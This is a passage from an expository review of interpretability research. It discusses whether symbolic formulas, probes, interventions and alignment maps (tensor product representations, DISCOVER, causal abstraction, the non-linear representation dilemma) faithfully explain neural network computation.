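A symbolic formula can fit a network's states closely even when those states lack the structure the formula describes. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this by building a network that encoded each letter in each position with its own random vector. DISCOVER still produced accurate replacements, because the formula had enough adjustable numbers to reproduce the whole table of vectors. But it failed completely on combinations of letter and position that were left out of the fitting.

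The researchers used this difference to test the trained networks. They fitted the formula without some filler-role pairs, for example by leaving out every list with C in third place, and then tested it on lists that contained those pairs. The networks themselves had seen these pairs in training. If a network systematically combines letters with positions, the formula can derive "C in third place" from C in other places and other letters in third place.

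They compared the results with the best score possible without a systematic method. Suppose three letters in a list are in unfamiliar positions. Once the other letters are in place, the remaining three can fill the gaps in six ways, so a guess is right one time in six. With n letters in unfamiliar positions, the chance is 1/n!.

The formula clearly beat this score in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and design for the small networks, in all seven language models (except at the first layer of some), and on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, failing only on arithmetic. In the trials used to tune the method, the arithmetic formula was right 43 per cent of the time with two unfamiliar pairs, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

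The successful fits often depended on a penalty that encouraged the filler and role vectors to use fewer dimensions. In tuning trials on states at full stops in three language models, accuracy with five unfamiliar pairs was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. The penalty cannot create a regularity that the states lack, so the high accuracy is still evidence of systematic combination. But the failures without the penalty show that a formula can reproduce a network's behaviour on familiar pairs without capturing the regularity.

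### Structures without steps

McCoy and colleagues say that a successful replacement does not show which roles a network uses, because a richer role scheme can always imitate a simpler one. For example, if a network represents only positions from the left, a formula with two-way positions will fit it perfectly by ignoring the positions from the right. To find out what the network represents, researchers would have to simplify the formula until any further cut reduced its accuracy, which McCoy and colleagues did not attempt.

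In the three-number adder, an extreme case, the hidden units hold a + b, a + b + c and c for inputs a, b and c, so a formula with the roles "first", "second" and "third" reproduces the hidden layer exactly. Using the formula to edit the hidden state also changes the output correctly. On the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden state is (3, 6, 3). Replacing "1 in first place", which contributes (1, 1, 0), with "4 in first place", which contributes (4, 4, 0), gives (6, 9, 3) and an output of 9, the correct sum of 4, 2 and 3. Yet the network has the same hidden state for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), so it does not represent any difference between first and second place.

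The researchers also chose the role schemes themselves, using what they knew about each task. They could do this because a simple symbolic program could perform the tasks perfectly, and the inputs were mostly sentences built from templates. For ordinary text, nobody has a complete list of roles to try. Soulos and colleagues had earlier developed a version of DISCOVER that learns its own roles, but McCoy and colleagues did not use it because they wanted to study how networks encode known structures.

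The study does not explain how a network builds these structures or uses them. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a complete feather rather than finding out how feathers grow. They do not claim that the networks calculate tensor products. The formula calculates each layer's state directly from the question, without modelling how the earlier layers produced it.

The fitted structure is not yet a derivation, because its fillers are the words and symbols of the question rather than results the model has worked out. A derivation of the answer to 7 + −6 × 3, for example, would include −18 as a step, but no filler stands for −18.

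The fitted states also could not hold such products in a form that a weighted sum could read. The formula adds a separate contribution from each symbol, and these contributions cannot add up to a product. If they could, 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 would equal 1 × 2 + 2 × 1, but the first total is 5 and the second is 4. When GPT-OSS answers correctly with replaced states, it must therefore complete the multiplication later, as it generates its answer. The experiment does not show how it does so, or whether the unaltered model also completes it that late.

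A decoded derivation has to establish four claims. These experiments support the first, that the states contain the expressions, and part of the last, that the expressions affect the output. They do not test whether one expression follows from another by a rule, or whether the network produces them in that order. A systematic encoding does not guarantee systematic behaviour, since networks often handle new combinations of familiar words badly.

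### Transformers compiled from symbolic programs

We know the steps of a network's computation when someone has written them. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a symbolic programming language and a compiler that turns programs in that language into transformer weights. The language can express any computation a computer can perform.

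A program in this language is a series of rules, each with a condition and an action. For example, one rule labels the current symbol as part of the example question if the symbol has no label yet and the previous symbol belongs to the example question. The compiler turns each rule into one layer of the network. The layer's attention selects a position that meets the condition, and the information it retrieves carries out the action. Some layers repeat until nothing changes.

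The main example is a task called Swap. The network sees one question and its answer, B C V D E and D E V B C, followed by a new question, F G V J K L. It has to infer the pattern and answer J K L V F G. The program does this in stages:

1. It labels each symbol as part of the example question, the example answer or the new question.
2. It identifies V as a fixed separator, because V appears in both questions, and treats B C and D E as the contents of two fields.
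3. It finds the same fields in the new question, where they contain F G and J K L.
4. It writes the answer one symbol at a time, following the order of fields in the example answer. At each point, it either continues the current field or starts the next one.

The network's states are tensor product representations. The roles are variables such as "position", "symbol" and "field", and the fillers are their current values. In the compiled network, each variable has its own block of units, but in an appendix to the 2025 version, Smolensky and colleagues show that the method would also work with variables spread over all the units. An action would then change a variable by this rule:

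- new state = old state + r ⊗ (new filler − old filler)

This is the same operation as the edit that turned CA into BA: [3, 1] + [1, 0] × (2 − 3) = [2, 1]. A layer of the compiled network makes this change as a step in the computation, whereas in McCoy and colleagues' experiments a researcher makes it from outside the network.

The appendix also describes a shorter program for reversing a list, written in an earlier language called RASP. It needs a two-layer transformer. In the first layer, every position averages a marker that is 1 at the start of the list and 0 elsewhere. For Q M Z, the average is 1/3, so the length is 3. The layer then calculates each position's opposite as length − position − 1, which turns positions 0, 1 and 2 into 2, 1 and 0. In the second layer, each position copies the letter from its opposite, which gives Z M Q. The states of McCoy and colleagues' list-reversing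 networks encode the letters and positions, but experiments have not shown how the networks use them to write the list backwards.

A compiled network's symbolic derivation is faithful by construction, because the compiler creates the network's states and connections from the program's rules. This shows that a transformer can carry out a symbolic derivation, but not that training produces one. Smolensky and colleagues stress that their work is about what transformers can compute, not what they can learn.

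Their network also differs from ordinary transformers. It has no MLPs, its attention selects a single exact match, and it resets each variable to one clean value after every layer. Smolensky and colleagues think trained transformers might do something similar with less tidy states, and suggest DISCOVER as one way to look for this. To confirm it, researchers would have to find such structures in successive layers of a trained network, then change the structure in one layer and check that the structure in the next changes as the rule predicts.

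## The objection that a representation can be present without explaining the behaviour

A network's states may contain exactly the structure that an explanation describes, and the explanation may still be wrong about how the network produces its output. This objection takes three forms:

- The structure is present, but the network does not use it.
- The network uses the structure, but how it produces the structure and how later layers read it remain unexplained.
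- The network uses the structure and the account of its computation is correct, but that account still does not explain the behaviour.

Experiments bear directly on the first two, while the last turns on what counts as an explanation.

### Constituents that a state encodes but does not contain

Aydede's *Language of Thought* traces the philosophical dispute behind the objection to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, so that anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. They explained this by proposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences have words, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. This left advocates of neural networks with a dilemma, because a network without such parts and processes could not explain systematicity, and a network that had them would only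 be a new way to run a symbolic system.

Smolensky offered tensor product representations as a solution to the problem of systematicity. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argued that this solution does not work. They began by stipulating that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is physically present whenever the other is. For example, the letter C is a classical constituent of the written string CA because nobody can write CA without writing C.

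A tensor product representation has no constituents of this kind. In the earlier example of letter pairs, the state for CA was [14, −2]. "C in first place" contributes [3, −3] to it, "A in second place" contributes [1, 1], and a constant adds [10, 0], but none of these lists appears in the state. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that because the constituents are not there, they cannot cause anything, and no process in the network can respond to them. They allowed that the state has constituents "in an extended sense", but accused Smolensky of confusing a representation that has a structure with one that only represents it. For example, the phrase "a pair of letters starting with C" represents the structure of CA without having it.

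Smolensky replied that the same mental representations can be correctly described at two levels, as patterns of activity spread over many units at the lower level and as symbolic structures at the higher level. On this view, the activity values are the causes, and the symbolic description captures regularities in how they behave. Guarini defended this position in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*. The argument continued through the 1990s. Smolensky published a further reply, which McLaughlin (1997) partially answered in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*. Fodor's (1997) *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* maintained that Smolensky's solution still did not work.

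Some arithmetic weakens the claim that a process cannot respond to a constituent that is not separately present. Suppose a later unit takes half the first number, subtracts half the second and then subtracts 5:

- for CA: 0.5 × 14 − 0.5 × (−2) − 5 = 3, which stands for C
- for BA: 0.5 × 13 − 0.5 × (−1) − 5 = 2, which stands for B

This unit responds to the first letter but not the second. McCoy and colleagues call the procedure unbinding and note that it is exact when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. In practice it can also be accurate when the role vectors are linearly dependent.

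Aydede observes that Fodor and McLaughlin never really argued that a network cannot process structure that is only implicit in its states, and seem to have found this obvious. Aydede considers it an empirical question. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed to have built a network that did such processing. Aydede does not rely on this claim, and argues that such a network would count as a symbolic system anyway, because how a system physically stores its constituents is an implementation detail.

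The causal view of faithfulness also supports Smolensky. If a cause is whatever makes a difference under intervention, then C is a cause, because replacing it with B changes the later unit's value from 3 to 2. A critic could insist that only the numbers 14 and −2 had any causal effect, but by the same reasoning only voltages have causal effects in a laptop, the standard example of a machine that processes symbols.

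In an article for Communications of the ACM, Walid Saba draws a more sweeping conclusion from the same debate, that nobody can explain a neural network. Infinitely many inputs and weights could have produced the same weighted sum, so Saba infers that nobody can recover the features a network has combined. But a trained network's weights are fixed, and its states contain many numbers. The number 14 alone could come from CA, BB or AC, but 14 and −2 together, under the known encoding, can only come from CA. Some sums do lose information, such as the a + b in the three-number adder. The network then no longer distinguishes a from b at that point, and this fact is part of an explanation of the network.

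Unbinding shows that a later unit could read a constituent, but not that any unit in a trained network does. The first form of the objection depends on whether one does.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Suppose a language model wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that nobody can assess this suggestion without an account of what it is for a network to represent a part of speech, and to represent it wrongly. Harding divides a network into an upstream part that produces a state and a downstream part that turns the state into an output, and sets three conditions for the states to represent a property:

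- Information: the states carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a state could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

A state misrepresents an input when it leads the downstream part to treat the input as having a property it lacks. Harding includes this condition because people usually want explanations of a model's failures as well as its successes. The conditions come from widely shared views in the philosophy of cognitive science, and Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

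The tests that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt (probing, removing and patching the information) correspond to these conditions. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives another test for the third condition. If performance improves when researchers shift the states towards the true value, some of the network's errors came from misrepresentation. On this account, a probe alone gives only an upper limit on the information the network could be using.

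### The base-digit experiment

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) found a clear case of a network representing information that it did not use. They chose a task with a known formula so they knew in advance which intermediate results to look for.

The task is to find one digit of a number written in another base. In base 16, for example, 255 has two digits, both equal to 15, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 on the right, and returns the digit at that position:

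- digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the first textbook step is to calculate Bᴰ = 16. The next is to divide 255 by 16, which gives about 15.94, and round down to 15. The last is to divide 15 by 16, which leaves a remainder of 15.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers, each from different random weights, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks gave exactly the right answer 99.83 per cent of the time on combinations of number and base held out of training.

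The researchers then trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a state's numbers. The textbook intermediates were easiest to read at the token that gives the digit position. This token comes after N and B in the input, so it can receive information about both through attention.

| Quantity | Where probes read it best | R² from the network's states | R² from N, B and D directly |
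|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | digit-position token, first layer | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / Bᴰ | digit-position token, third layer | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ | digit-position token, third layer | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| the answer | output position, last layer | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The last column shows how well a weighted sum of the three inputs predicts each quantity. Probes on the network's states predict the quantities much better, so they were not just exploiting simple correlations. The quantities also appear in roughly the order of the formula, which suggests but does not establish that the network follows the textbook steps.

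One warning sign was that probes could read the intermediates from untrained networks with the same design and starting weights, in some cases nearly as well as from the trained networks. Training closed 98 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect reading for Bᴰ, but never more than about a third of it for the two quotients. Darade and Thorat suggest that the network's architecture, the way the input divides into tokens and the range of the data made these quantities readable from the start.

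To find out what the network uses, they ran it on one question and replaced everything that the output positions read from the digit-position token, at every layer, with what that token supplied on a second question. Suppose the first question is the one above, with the answer 15, and the second differs only in having N = 100. Its quotient is 100 / 16 = 6.25, which gives the answer 6. If the output positions take the quotient from the digit-position token, the network should now answer 6. The results for all three kinds of swap were:

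| The second question differs only in | Network keeps the first answer | Network gives the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions therefore get information from this token about which digit to return, but none about N or B that affects the answer, even though probes can read quantities that depend on all three.

The results of blocking attention were consistent with this. When the researchers stopped the output positions from reading this token in the last six layers, accuracy stayed at 99.75 per cent. Blocking it in every layer except the first reduced accuracy to 35 per cent. Most of the useful information therefore passes early, slightly before the quotients are most readable. The researchers also found a smaller circuit that kept about a fifth of the attention connections and still answered correctly 93.4 per cent of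 the time. In this circuit, information about N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes and came together only there.

The swaps are decisive about the quotients at the digit-position token, at least as far as this can be judged from the final answers. In the input order used for these tests, only the output positions come after that token, so its states can affect the answer only through those positions. The swaps are much less decisive about the formula, because Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, and the network may well calculate N / Bᴰ there. Their claim covers one route in small networks trained on a single task, although a five-layer network behaved the same way.

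They also suggest why a network might contain results that it never uses. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so operations needed at the output positions may also run at the digit-position token and leave similar, unused quantities there.

This result fits an older one from 2021, when Geiger and colleagues compared probes with interchange interventions on a model that classifies the logical relation between two sentences. Probes detected an intermediate relation in many more places than the interventions did, and only a few places held it in a form that affected the output.

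### Correct counts and wrong answers

Darade and Thorat's networks almost always got the answer right. Several studies from 2026 instead report cases in which a language model's states contain the right value but its answer is wrong.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked small language models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8, but linear probes read the right count from its internal states with an R² above 0.99 at every layer after the input. High scores may have been easy to achieve, because Venkatesh fitted the probes to 13 prompts that differed only in the number of repeats, so a probe that measured prompt length would have scored just as well.

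Venkatesh traces the wrong answer to a single MLP seven-eighths of the way through the model, which he or she describes as overwriting the correct count. The evidence for that description is mixed. Venkatesh used the method that Brauer and colleagues applied to the states at filler tokens to read the number the model was about to give. For every list tested between 8 and 15 words long, the leading number was 12 just before the MLP and 8 just after it. So the model was not about to give the right count before the MLP acted. When Venkatesh disabled the MLP, some wrong answers changed to other wrong answers, and none became right.

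The description fits Llama-3.2-3B better. This model answered 14 for ten apples. After Venkatesh replaced the output of a late MLP with its average output on lists of different words, the model answered 9 for nine apples, 11 for ten and 11 for eleven.

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, proposes a geometric reason for such failures. A model scores each possible next word by multiplying its final state by a list of weights for that word and adding up the results. Suppose that a count c shifts the state along a direction v, and that w is the list of weights for a digit:

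- score = w · (state + c v) = w · state + c (w · v)

If the direction representing a count is perpendicular to the weights for a digit, their dot product is zero and the count has no effect on the digit's score. In Qwen3-8B, probes can predict the number of animals mentioned in a passage with an R² above 0.99, but the cosine between the count's direction and the weights for the digits was never more than 0.032, where 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are usually about as close to perpendicular, so this result shows that training had not aligned the two, rather than that something was keeping them apart.

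Garcia tested the idea by retraining only the output weights for the nine digits. When the model had to choose among those digits, its accuracy rose from 13.7 to 60.7 per cent. When it could write anything, it never gave the right answer. A small trained adjustment to the attention layers raised accuracy in free writing to 83.1 per cent, so the failure must begin before the output weights. Both repairs train the network to do something new with the count. They are good evidence that the information was available, but they do not show what the original network did with it.

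*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler failure that involves no counting. A prompt assigns "apple" to one name and then "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and asks for the value of the first name. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B often gave the wrong value. On those errors, a linear probe recovered the right value from the last layer 74 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent by chance. Repeating the assignment close to the question almost eliminated the errors. Even with 1,024 tokens of filler, it raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400.

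Karim and colleagues define what it means for information to be present but unused. Let V be the right value, H the network's state just before it answers, and Y its answer. Mutual information, written I, measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

- available information = I(V; H)
- used information = I(V; Y)

If a probe's reading contains more information about the right value than the network's answer does, the network has failed to use some of the information it had. This comparison works well for detecting unused information but is a poor test of use, because the answer may contain the information for some other reason. In the base-digit networks, the answer equals the rounded quotient whenever that quotient is smaller than the base. The answer therefore contains a lot of information about the quotient, although the output positions never read the quotient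 from the digit-position token.

A wrong answer is also weaker evidence that a network ignores a representation than an output that stays the same when researchers swap the representation for another. A network may use a correct count badly, for example by adding a fixed bias to it, and the count would then be one of the causes of the error. To rule this out in the counting models, researchers would have to change the count in the model's state and see whether the wrong answer changes too.

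### States that matter although a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is no more conclusive than a successful one. In the hand-built network that compares two pairs of objects, the first hidden layer determines the answer, and copying two of its units from another run can change the answer from no to yes. But a linear probe trained to predict the answer from that layer would do no better than guessing, because the answer depends on whether the two pairs have the same status, and none of the layer's four units is correlated with the answer over the 16 possible inputs. A probe with a hidden layer could learn to predict the answer perfectly.

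For example, one of Venkatesh's checks used two wordings of the counting question with a trained model, Llama-3.2-3B. Both wordings led to a reading of 10 just before the late MLP, but the model answered 14 to one and 10 to the other. The states must have differed in some way that affected the answer but that the reading did not capture.

Two probes can also disagree about the same states. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied failed attempts at mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models. In some attempts, a single step had put the right answer out of reach, while in others the answer had stayed within reach to the end. A probe for confidence in the answer, trained on the larger model, gave the ruined attempt the higher score in 76 per cent of comparisons between the two kinds. A probe with a different training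 design did so in only 40 per cent. No single probe was better at finding the ruinous step than a rule based on the attempt's length. Subhnil and colleagues limit this finding to the probes, layers and labels they tried. So a probe gives an upper limit on the information a network could use only if no better probe exists.

### What successful edits establish

Defenders of representational explanations can accept all these cases and reply that the cases count only against probing by itself. On their view, if researchers edit the supposed representation and the output changes as predicted, the network must have been using it.

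A well-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes can read the position of the pieces from its internal states. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies Fodor's condition that genuine representations must have causal powers, and notes that a probe might work out the board from information that the model does not use. Researchers therefore edited the representation of the board that the probe had found, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. McCoy and colleagues' edits to fillers and roles are the same kind of evidence.

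This reply is strong against the charge that the network does not use the representation. The base-digit experiment strengthens it because the swaps were interventions, so they could distinguish information the network uses from information it doesn't. A successful edit is evidence that the network uses the information, because the edit could have failed.

The reply also bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's argument. If researchers subtract one filler's contribution and add another's, and the network then behaves as though the new filler had been in the input, its processing is sensitive to constituents that no single unit contains. Anyone who still denies that the constituent was a cause is disagreeing about the meaning of "cause", since they predict the same result.

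A successful edit supports this conclusion only for the states and inputs that researchers tested, and only if it changed what they meant to change. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) warns that researchers often cannot ensure that an edit to a state affects only the chosen property. An edit meant to make a noun plural could also alter what the state encodes about the noun's meaning, and this second change might be what affected the output. Specific predictions reduce this risk. A side effect might easily disturb a model's arithmetic, but it would seldom turn −14 into exactly −34, as one edit to GPT-OSS was meant to do.

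Successful edits are a much weaker answer to the objection that we still haven't explained how a network produces and reads a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto. A person who lines up the map's compass with a real one will reliably reach the right place, while a person who lines it up the opposite way will reliably get lost. The map is the same in both cases, so what it represents does not explain the behaviour without an account of how the person reads it. Yetman uses this example against Harding's third condition, since the person gets lost even though the map contains no error. The same problem arises for a network, because an accurate account of a state does not explain what the later layers do with it.

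In the list-reversing networks of McCoy and colleagues, the half that writes the list from a single state could work in at least two ways. It might keep the whole list in its state and count backwards through the positions, or it might write the last letter, delete it from the state and repeat with whichever letter is now last. Both procedures give the same output for every list, including every edited one, so no edit to the original state could distinguish them.

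An edit made partway through the writing could distinguish a network that deletes letters from one that counts positions. Suppose the list is Q M Z, the network has just written Z, and researchers now set the state to include "Z in third place". If the network deletes letters, this edit restores the Z it had removed, and it will write Z again. In a network that counts positions, Z would still be in the state, so the edit would change nothing and the next letter would be M.

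The base-digit networks leave a similar gap, since nobody has explained how the output positions turn N, B and D into a digit. A formula that gives the right digit describes the result, but so far there is no evidence that it describes the steps the network takes to compute it.

How much this matters depends on what an explanation claims. If it claims only that a state encodes certain letters in certain positions and that the output depends on them, successful edits can be enough. If it claims that the network carries out a series of symbolic steps, researchers have to test each step with a separate edit. In principle, they could continue until the tested states were only one layer apart, and anyone can inspect the arithmetic of a single layer. They might also find that no symbolic rule describes what happens between two states that both have a clear symbolic structure. Smolensky's two levels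 of description allow for this, and in that case only a numerical account of that part of the computation would be faithful.

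## How freely may a network's states be translated into an algorithm?

Testing a symbolic step by editing a network's state requires an alignment map, which translates the state into the algorithm's variables and back. For the letter pairs, the map translated [14, −2] into CA, which is little more than reading the state. A more flexible map can do part of the computation, so a successful test may be due more to the map than to the network.

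### Triviality arguments

Philosophers met the same problem when they asked what makes a physical system run a computation. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, start from Hilary Putnam's early proposal that a system implements a computation if some mapping pairs the system's states with the computation's so that their transitions match. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that accounts this simple are trivial, because under them almost any system implements almost any computation.

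A rock warming in the sun is 11 degrees at nine o'clock, 12 at ten, 13 at eleven and 14 at noon. A machine with two states runs through A, B, A, B. If 11 and 13 stand for A, and 12 and 14 stand for B, every transition in the machine has a matching transition in the rock. But the rock is not computing anything, because whoever chose the mapping already knew the sequence and built it in.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied that implementation requires more than a matching sequence. On his account, each of the several components of a computation's state must correspond to a part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The rock fails because changing one part of it would not produce the behaviour that the machine would show after the matching change. Causal abstraction is a precise version of this requirement, in which interventions on the network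 and the algorithm must have matching effects.

### A circuit that never stores the second comparison

A causal requirement still allows some odd translations. Geiger and colleagues give an example based on the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike. The standard algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if the first pair matches and B₂ to 1 if the second pair matches, and answers yes (C = 1) if B₁ and B₂ are equal. Their alternative circuit also has two intermediate variables:

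- D₁ = 1 if the first pair matches, otherwise 0
- D₂ = 1 if the two pairs are alike, otherwise 0, computed from all four inputs in one step
- C = D₂

D₂ is already the final answer, and the circuit never stores whether the second pair matches. Yet it translates exactly into the standard algorithm:

- B₁ = D₁
- B₂ = 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal, otherwise 0

The answer is yes exactly when the two comparisons agree, so the answer and the first comparison together determine the second. The translation also works in reverse, because D₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal.

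Suppose a researcher tests this translation with an interchange intervention. The base input is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source input is (1, 0, 1, 1), and the circuit outputs "no" for both.

1. On the base input, D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, which translates to B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0.
2. On the source input, B₁ = 0. The researcher copies this value across, which gives B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 0.
3. Translating back gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1, because B₁ and B₂ are now equal.
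4. The circuit copies D₂ to the output and answers yes.

The algorithm also predicts yes, and it is right for every other exchange of this kind. But the map compared B₁ with B₂ in the third step, and the circuit only copied the result. If the researcher patches D₁ without a translation, the answer stays no, because D₁ has no effect on the output.

Without the map, making the same change requires rewiring the circuit. Setting B₁ to 0 means holding D₁ at 0 and replacing the rule for D₂ with one that gives 1 when the third and fourth objects differ. Geiger and colleagues are nevertheless inclined to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. The translation gives complete control of the circuit in the algorithm's terms and allows one variable to change while the others stay fixed. But accepting the algorithm as an account of how the circuit reached its answer is too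 generous, because the answer never depended on D₁.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that translations of this sort are almost always available. They allow any map that is reversible and translates each layer separately. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
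- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, for each possible answer, there is some state from which the rest of the network would give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions only use values that real inputs can produce.

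For large models, the assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives every input its own state, if we ignore rounding. Some small networks, such as the three-number adder, give different inputs the same state. Language models with very large vocabularies can in principle violate the assumption about answers, but in practice they seem able to produce every word.

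The proof constructs the map in two stages. The first covers states that the network reaches before any exchange at that layer. The map translates each of these states into a list of numbers, any one of which identifies the state. This is possible because there are far more real numbers than reachable states. If 0.417 appears only in the translation of one sentence's state, it is enough to look up anything about that sentence, including the value of any variable in any algorithm. Each variable gets one such number, and the spare numbers preserve the rest of the information.

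The second stage deals with exchanges, which put a number from one input beside numbers from another. The result is usually a combination that no ordinary run produces, and the map may translate it back into any state not already taken. Since the combination determines the algorithm's answer, the proof assigns it a state from which the network gives that answer. Such states cannot run out, because each is surrounded by a region of others that lead to the same answer.

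After the exchange, the network only has to turn the chosen state into the answer that the proof chose it to produce. As in the recoded circuit, the map carries out the algorithm. If researchers may use any map, a perfect alignment gives them no reason to prefer one algorithm for the task over another. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma: restricting the map may cause researchers to miss information that the network encodes in a complicated way, but leaving it unrestricted makes a successful alignment uninformative.

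### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

A proof that a map exists does not guarantee that it can be found, so Sutter and colleagues also trained three kinds of map. The first left the units unchanged, and the second rotated the state, as distributed alignment search does. The third and most flexible was a reversible neural network, which can transform the state nonlinearly and becomes more flexible with more layers.

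The first experiment used the task about pairs. Each object was a list of four random numbers, and the trained network, which had three hidden layers of 16 units, was right more than 99 per cent of the time. With rotations as the map, the standard algorithm fitted much less well at the third layer than at the earlier ones. With the reversible network as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so where the trained network appeared to hold the two comparisons depended on the map. The most powerful maps also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights, where guessing would be right about half the time.

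The other main experiment used the indirect-object task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet the maps reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size. The maps were less accurate on the two smallest models after training, perhaps because information becomes harder to extract from small models' states late in training.

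The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave almost perfect accuracy from the beginning, before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Training therefore seems to make the relevant information easier to reach. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to conclude that the model encodes this information linearly, but say they cannot justify that formally.

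An algorithm that always gives the right answer can align perfectly with a model that cannot do the task. Geiger and colleagues list solving the task among the theorem's conditions, but the original paper's experiments also included models that cannot solve it, and its abstract emphasises these. The theorem needs the condition because, without an exchange, translating a state and translating it back leaves it unchanged. The network then gives its own answer, and no map can correct it. Interchange-intervention accuracy mostly measures runs in which something has changed, and in those runs the map can make even an untrained model give the right answer. A score of 100 per cent on such a model therefore does not amount to a full causal abstraction, and researchers should always report the model's ordinary accuracy beside it.

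The summary by Geiger and colleagues is misleading about how hard the maps were to learn. They write that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to find suitable maps, and that reversible networks could not learn them. This is true of only one algorithm for the task about pairs. That algorithm's single intermediate variable is an exact copy of the first object, and all three kinds of map scored about 50 per cent on it. When trained on 1,000 examples, the reversible network reached over 99 per cent on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55 per cent even on its training data. The map was probably too small for such a complicated function. Reversible networks usually learned nearly perfect maps for the other algorithms, though sometimes slowly. In one run the error hardly changed for about 2,000 steps and then fell suddenly.

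A further experiment is more informative because the right algorithm was known. The task used three pairs of objects, and the answer was yes if the second pair matched and at least one of the others did too. One algorithm, called "both-first" here, checks whether pairs 1 and 2 both match and whether pairs 2 and 3 both match, and answers yes if either check succeeds. The other, "either-first", checks whether pair 2 matches and whether pair 1 or pair 3 matches, and answers yes if both checks succeed. Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, one for each algorithm, to hold that algorithm's variables in the second layer. They then tested both algorithms on both networks at that layer.

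| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Rotation, right algorithm | Rotation, wrong algorithm | Reversible network as the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-first | perfect | about 75% | almost no difference between the two |
| Either-first | perfect | about 65% | perfect for both |

Rotations identified the right algorithm each time, and the more powerful map lost the distinction.

### Restrictions on the map

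These results favour allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. That rule would exclude the recoded circuit, since no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ can represent whether the two are equal. The rule also fits how networks work, since units in a later layer start from a weighted sum of their inputs and so can easily use linearly encoded information.

However, some networks encode information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe work by Csordás and colleagues, who trained small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) to repeat lists of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction identified the symbol and its length identified the position, so the same symbol in two positions lay along a single line. A linear map cannot separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that was encoded non-linearly and affected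 the output, but researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find one. Sutter and colleagues also found that the accuracy of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

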